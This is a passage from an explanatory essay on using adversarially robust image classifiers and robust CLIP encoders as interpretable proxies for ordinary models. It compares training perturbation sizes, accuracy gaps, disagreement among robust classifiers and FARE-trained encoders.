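Salient ImageNet's ranking of the top five units for each class depends on the last layer's weights as well as on the units. If these results carry over to single units, a second robust network might have similar units for water, fingers and branches but a different top five for "drake".

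## Which robust model stands closest to an ordinary one

If two robust networks can rank similar units differently, the explanation a team gets depends on which proxy it picks. The easiest property to vary is ε, the perturbation size used in training. Barlow and Salient ImageNet both took their units from a ResNet-50 trained with ε = 3, measured in Euclidean length. Evidence suggests that networks trained with a smaller ε are more like ordinary ones.

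### Pictures matched in one network and shown to others

In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer and colleagues took pairs of photographs from different classes and used representation inversion to alter one until a source network represented it much like the other, the target. They limited the change in each pixel value to 16 brightness steps out of 255. They then showed the altered picture and the target to a second network that they had not used to make the alteration. As with STIR, a close match in the second network suggests that it responds to some of the same patterns as the source.

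The source networks were ten ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, one ordinary and nine robust with ε from 0.01 to 5. Each supplied 9,900 altered pictures, one for each combination of 990 starting photographs and ten targets. The second networks were 12 ordinary ones, including four that use transformers, one of them CLIP.

Springer and colleagues scored each pair of representations, a and b, by cosine similarity:

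$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|_2\,\|b\|_2}$$

The score is 1 if one list of activations is a scaled-up copy of the other. Many networks have no negative activations, so even unrelated pictures can score well above zero. For example, the lists (3, 1) and (1, 3) score 0.6. The scores have no baseline for unrelated pictures, so they can be compared within a row of the table but not between rows.

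| Ordinary network shown the pictures | Source ε = 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50V2 | 0.284 | 0.497 | 0.510 | 0.484 | 0.380 | 0.321 |
| VGG16 | 0.333 | 0.528 | 0.520 | 0.486 | 0.383 | 0.333 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.672 | 0.726 | 0.706 | 0.679 | 0.616 | 0.584 |
| ViT | 0.066 | 0.195 | 0.206 | 0.203 | 0.120 | 0.086 |
| CLIP | 0.529 | 0.585 | 0.606 | 0.613 | 0.581 | 0.566 |
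| Mean of all 12 | 0.325 | 0.455 | 0.452 | 0.434 | 0.353 | 0.314 |

Measured by similarity, a slightly robust ResNet-50 is a better guide to an ordinary network than another ordinary network is. Similarity peaked at a source ε of 0.1 to 0.5 for the convolutional networks and mostly at 0.5 to 1 for those with transformers. The ordinary source did poorly even with the closely related ResNet-50V2.

The ε = 3 source beat the ordinary source on eight of the 12 networks, but its average advantage was only about a fifth of the ε = 0.1 source's. The ε = 5 source did slightly worse on average than the ordinary source. Springer and colleagues suspect that very robust networks ignore many of the fragile patterns that ordinary ones use, as one would expect from the relabelling experiments of Ilyas and colleagues.

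Some of the decline could come from the limit on pixel changes, which was the same for every source. Engstrom and colleagues found that a robust network's representation changes little until the picture has changed a great deal. At ε = 5, the source network's representation of an altered picture may still be far from its target, which would leave the second network less to respond to. Dividing each score by the similarity reached in the source would show how much this matters.

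The limit also means that the scores mainly reflect patterns that small changes can alter, since a change of 16 brightness steps can't add a bird feeder to a photograph of a desk. Barlow and Salient ImageNet focus on large, visible features, and a network trained with ε = 3 might share more of those with ordinary networks than the table suggests.

Springer and colleagues argue that studying one slightly robust network could reveal properties that apply to all ordinary ones. The scores don't support a claim that strong, because they show that the average response of an ordinary network moves towards the target, but not which features the network shares with the source or how much weight it gives them.

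Other evidence favours a smaller ε. In networks trained against ℓ2 attacks, shape bias and reliance on backgrounds both tended to grow with ε, so lowering ε should lead to fewer explanations that wrongly suggest the ordinary model relies on backgrounds.

### Readability at small ε

A perturbation of length 0.1, spread evenly over a picture, changes each pixel value by about a fifteenth of one brightness step, while one of length 3 changes it by about two steps. It isn't obvious that training against perturbations of length 0.1 would make a network's explanations readable.

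*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* contains the most direct measurement, a comparison of networks' gradients with a diffusion model's. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju scored the similarity with LPIPS, which compares the activations that two images produce in an older network, AlexNet, and agrees fairly well with human judgements. On CIFAR-10 the similarity peaked at moderate robustness, but on full-size ImageNet pictures it kept rising gradually with robustness across the pre-trained networks they tested. So on ImageNet, raising ε from about 0.5 to 3 seems to make the gradients more readable while reducing the overlap with ordinary networks.

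*On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues, 2020) is less pessimistic. It reports that even networks trained with a low ε have readable features, with accuracy close to that of ordinary networks, and that these features help to locate objects in photographs. The two findings may not conflict, because a "low" ε in one study may count as moderate in the other, and locating an object requires only a rough map, whereas LPIPS rewards a detailed likeness.

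Both studies concern gradients, but the people who interpreted units for Barlow and Salient ImageNet relied mostly on heatmaps. Researchers can make heatmaps, and collect the photographs that most activate a unit, for a network with any ε, so by lowering ε they would mainly lose the feature attacks.

This argument also weakens the case for using a proxy at all. If heatmaps and photographs are enough to name a unit, a team can make both from the target's own units without having to ask whether a proxy resembles the target. A slightly robust proxy is worth using only if its units are easier to name than the target's, or if its feature attacks are still readable.

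A team could test this directly by building Barlow's trees from the units of networks trained with each ε, measuring how well each tree separates the ordinary target's errors on new photographs, and asking people to describe the units. The ordinary network's own units would be the baseline. The best ε would be the one that produces units people can describe consistently and trees that still separate the target's errors.

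### The accuracy gap

Lower accuracy is another reason to avoid a very robust proxy. The robust ResNet-50 used for Salient ImageNet is about 18 points less accurate than an ordinary one, while the gap is about three points at ε = 0.5.

Newer robust networks have closed part of the accuracy gap with ordinary ones without giving up robustness. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares ordinary models with those listed on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. The ranking's 30 ImageNet models resist changes of up to 4/255 to each pixel value. Their mean accuracy on unaltered photographs rose from 62.56% for models published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024, the most recent year in the ranking. The most robust model, a version of the Swin-L transformer, classifies 78.80% of unaltered photographs correctly and 62.12% under attack.

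| Comparison on unaltered ImageNet photographs | Robust | Ordinary | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ε = 3 in Euclidean length | 57.90% | 76.13% | 18.2 |
| Mean of the 30 ranked models, against the same designs with ordinary training | 73.12% | 81.64% | 8.5 |
| Most robust ranked model, against the best ordinary model of any design | 78.80% | 91.00% | 12.2 |

The 8.5-point figure probably understates the gap for some older designs, because Bunzel used the original published training recipes as the baseline, and better recipes have since raised the accuracy of ordinary networks such as ResNet-50. The last row overstates the accuracy lost to robust training, since the two models differ in design as well as training.

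The less accurate a proxy is than its target, the more errors it must make that the target doesn't. Of 1,000 test photographs, the ordinary ResNet-50 gets about 239 wrong and the robust one about 421. Even if the robust network misses every photograph that the ordinary one misses, about 182 of its errors, or 43%, are on photographs that the ordinary network gets right. If the two made their errors independently, they would share only about 100. The true number of shared errors is probably between 100 and 239, because some photographs are hard for nearly every network.

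If a team studied the robust network's errors, at least two-fifths of them would thus be errors that the team's own classifier doesn't make. The tiger cats in the Barlow study were an example of such errors. The minimum is still 32% when calculated from the average accuracies of the ranked models and their ordinary counterparts.

Barlow avoids the most obvious form of this problem when the target is an ordinary model, because it looks for units that separate the target's own errors. But the robust network's low accuracy can still limit which units Barlow has to work with. Suppose a robust network can't tell two breeds of terrier apart because they differ in coat texture. It probably has no unit that responds clearly to that texture. If the ordinary classifier confuses the breeds only when the coat is wet, its errors will fall in every leaf of the tree, and the tree will give no useful rule.

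Equal accuracy wouldn't solve the problem either, since two classifiers can each get 80% of photographs right and miss different ones. Before relying on a proxy, a team should count the photographs that both networks miss and compare that count with the number expected by chance, as the error consistency metric does. The team should also do this for each class, because a proxy may share the target's errors on ships but not on dogs.

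### Robust classifiers that disagree with each other

The choice of robust network matters even among the best. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) compared four high-performing robust classifiers: a ResNet-101, a ConvNeXt-L and two transformers, ViT-B and Swin-L. All four had learned to resist changes of up to 4/255 to each pixel value.

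For each pair of classifiers, the researchers adjusted the inputs of an image generator until the classifiers gave different labels to the same picture, each with high probability. For example, one classifier might call the picture a lion and the other a golden retriever. The researchers made 1,008 such pictures, using eight ImageNet classes, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels for each.

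The four robust classifiers were tested on pictures made so that two of them would choose opposite labels. Each classifier matched participants' choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Participants had to pick one of the two labels, so exactly one classifier agreed with each choice and the average over all four had to be 50%. None of the four did much better than the others, so none stands out as the robust network whose categories are closest to human ones.

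A fairer test used 17 other robust classifiers, which had no part in making the pictures. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues chose pictures that robust networks disagree about, so these figures don't measure performance on normal photographs.

The experiment shows that four robust networks with readable gradients can't all be right about what makes a lion. It compares them with people, so it doesn't show which of the four is closest to an ordinary network. If a ResNet-101 and a Swin-L confidently give one picture different labels, their explanations would also differ, and a team would need evidence from its own target model to choose between them. Explaining the target with several robust proxies and keeping only the features they share would remove some features that are peculiar to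 one network, but not those that adversarial training adds to all of them, such as extra reliance on the background.

### Robust versions of CLIP

For vision-language models, the most promising proxy starts from the target model. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training puts an image's embedding close to its caption's. Many vision-language models use a CLIP image encoder, so a readable version of that encoder could help explain those models.

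Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, made such versions by two methods. TeCoA continues training the image encoder on adversarial versions of ImageNet photographs, using their labels. FARE, which the same four researchers introduced in 2024, uses no labels. For each photograph x, it minimises

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(\phi,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\left\|\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)-\phi(x+\delta)\right\|_2^2$$

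φ_orig is the ordinary encoder, which stays fixed, and φ is its robust copy. Training adjusts φ to map every slightly altered version of a photograph to the embedding that φ_orig gives the unaltered photograph.

This makes the FARE encoder very different from the proxies behind Barlow and Salient ImageNet, which learned from ImageNet's labels and had no connection to the target. The change δ can be zero, so the loss is at least the squared distance between the two encoders' embeddings of the unaltered photograph. If training makes the loss small for a photograph, the proxy's embedding of it must be close to the target's.

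A small adversarial change to a picture can move the ordinary encoder's embedding a long way, but FARE trains the copy to keep its embedding close to that of the unaltered picture. The two encoders are therefore meant to differ on altered pictures. The copy can reveal features that the ordinary encoder uses on normal photographs, but it will miss the fragile patterns that also move the ordinary encoder's embedding.

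One of the paper's practical tests suggests that FARE keeps the copy close to the original. Croce and colleagues built a filter for pornographic images that gives each picture the category of the labelled picture with the most similar encoding. With a ConvNeXt-B encoder, the filter correctly classified 91.6% of unsafe pictures using ordinary CLIP, 92.2% using the FARE version and 79.0% using the TeCoA version. It correctly classified 89.4%, 88.6% and 74.2% of safe pictures, respectively. But similar accuracy doesn't show that ordinary CLIP and the FARE version make the same mistakes.

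The models did differ on a second test, NIGHTS, a dataset of human judgements about which of two pictures looks more like a third. Ordinary CLIP matched the human judgements 87.2% of the time, the FARE version 90.6% and the TeCoA version 92.3%. Croce and colleagues present this as an advantage of robust training, which it is for measuring similarity. It is a drawback for explaining the ordinary encoder, because the FARE version must give a different answer from ordinary CLIP on at least 3.4% of the comparisons. The difference is small, but it makes the proxy look more sensible than the model it is meant to explain.

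The robust encoders are much easier to interpret. In *feature inversion*, which is representation inversion applied to embeddings, Croce and colleagues start from a noisy grey image and try to recover a chosen photograph from its embedding. Ordinary CLIP produces noise, while a robust ConvNeXt-B recovers the photograph's subject, colours and layout, and sometimes small text, although the embedding contains only 640 numbers. Starting from different noise mostly shifts the picture slightly or flips it left to right.

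*Text inversion* starts from a written prompt instead of a photograph and changes the image until its embedding lines up with that of the prompt. The robust encoders produced recognisable paintings and public figures, while ordinary CLIP again produced mostly noise. The robust encoders can't have learned these from the extra training, because ImageNet's labels don't name individual paintings or politicians and FARE doesn't use text, so the knowledge must come from the original CLIP. This is better evidence of a link between proxy and target than any feature picture from a separately trained ResNet-50.

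Inverting the robust copy doesn't show that ordinary CLIP recognises a painting by the features visible in the inverted picture. The robust copy may have kept the painting's outline and colours and dropped a fine texture that the original relies on more. The paper's main text reports no test of the inverted pictures on the ordinary encoder. The test would be easy, because the ordinary encoder is available and needs to embed each picture only once. If it gave an inverted picture nearly the same embedding as the original photograph, the visible features would be enough for it too. The test needs two baselines, the similarity of unrelated photographs and that of different photographs of the same subject, because CLIP's embeddings can be fairly similar for any two pictures.

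Croce and colleagues point out that the FARE encoder can replace the ordinary one in a vision-language model without any change to the language part. A team could show both versions a photograph of a feeder with no birds and ask whether it contains a hummingbird. If only the robust version answers "yes", the feeder is a false alarm for the model in use. If both do, the team could remove the feeder and ask the ordinary version again to see whether the feeder caused the error. But making the robust copy requires the ordinary encoder's weights, so a team can't use this method on a commercial model whose weights are private.
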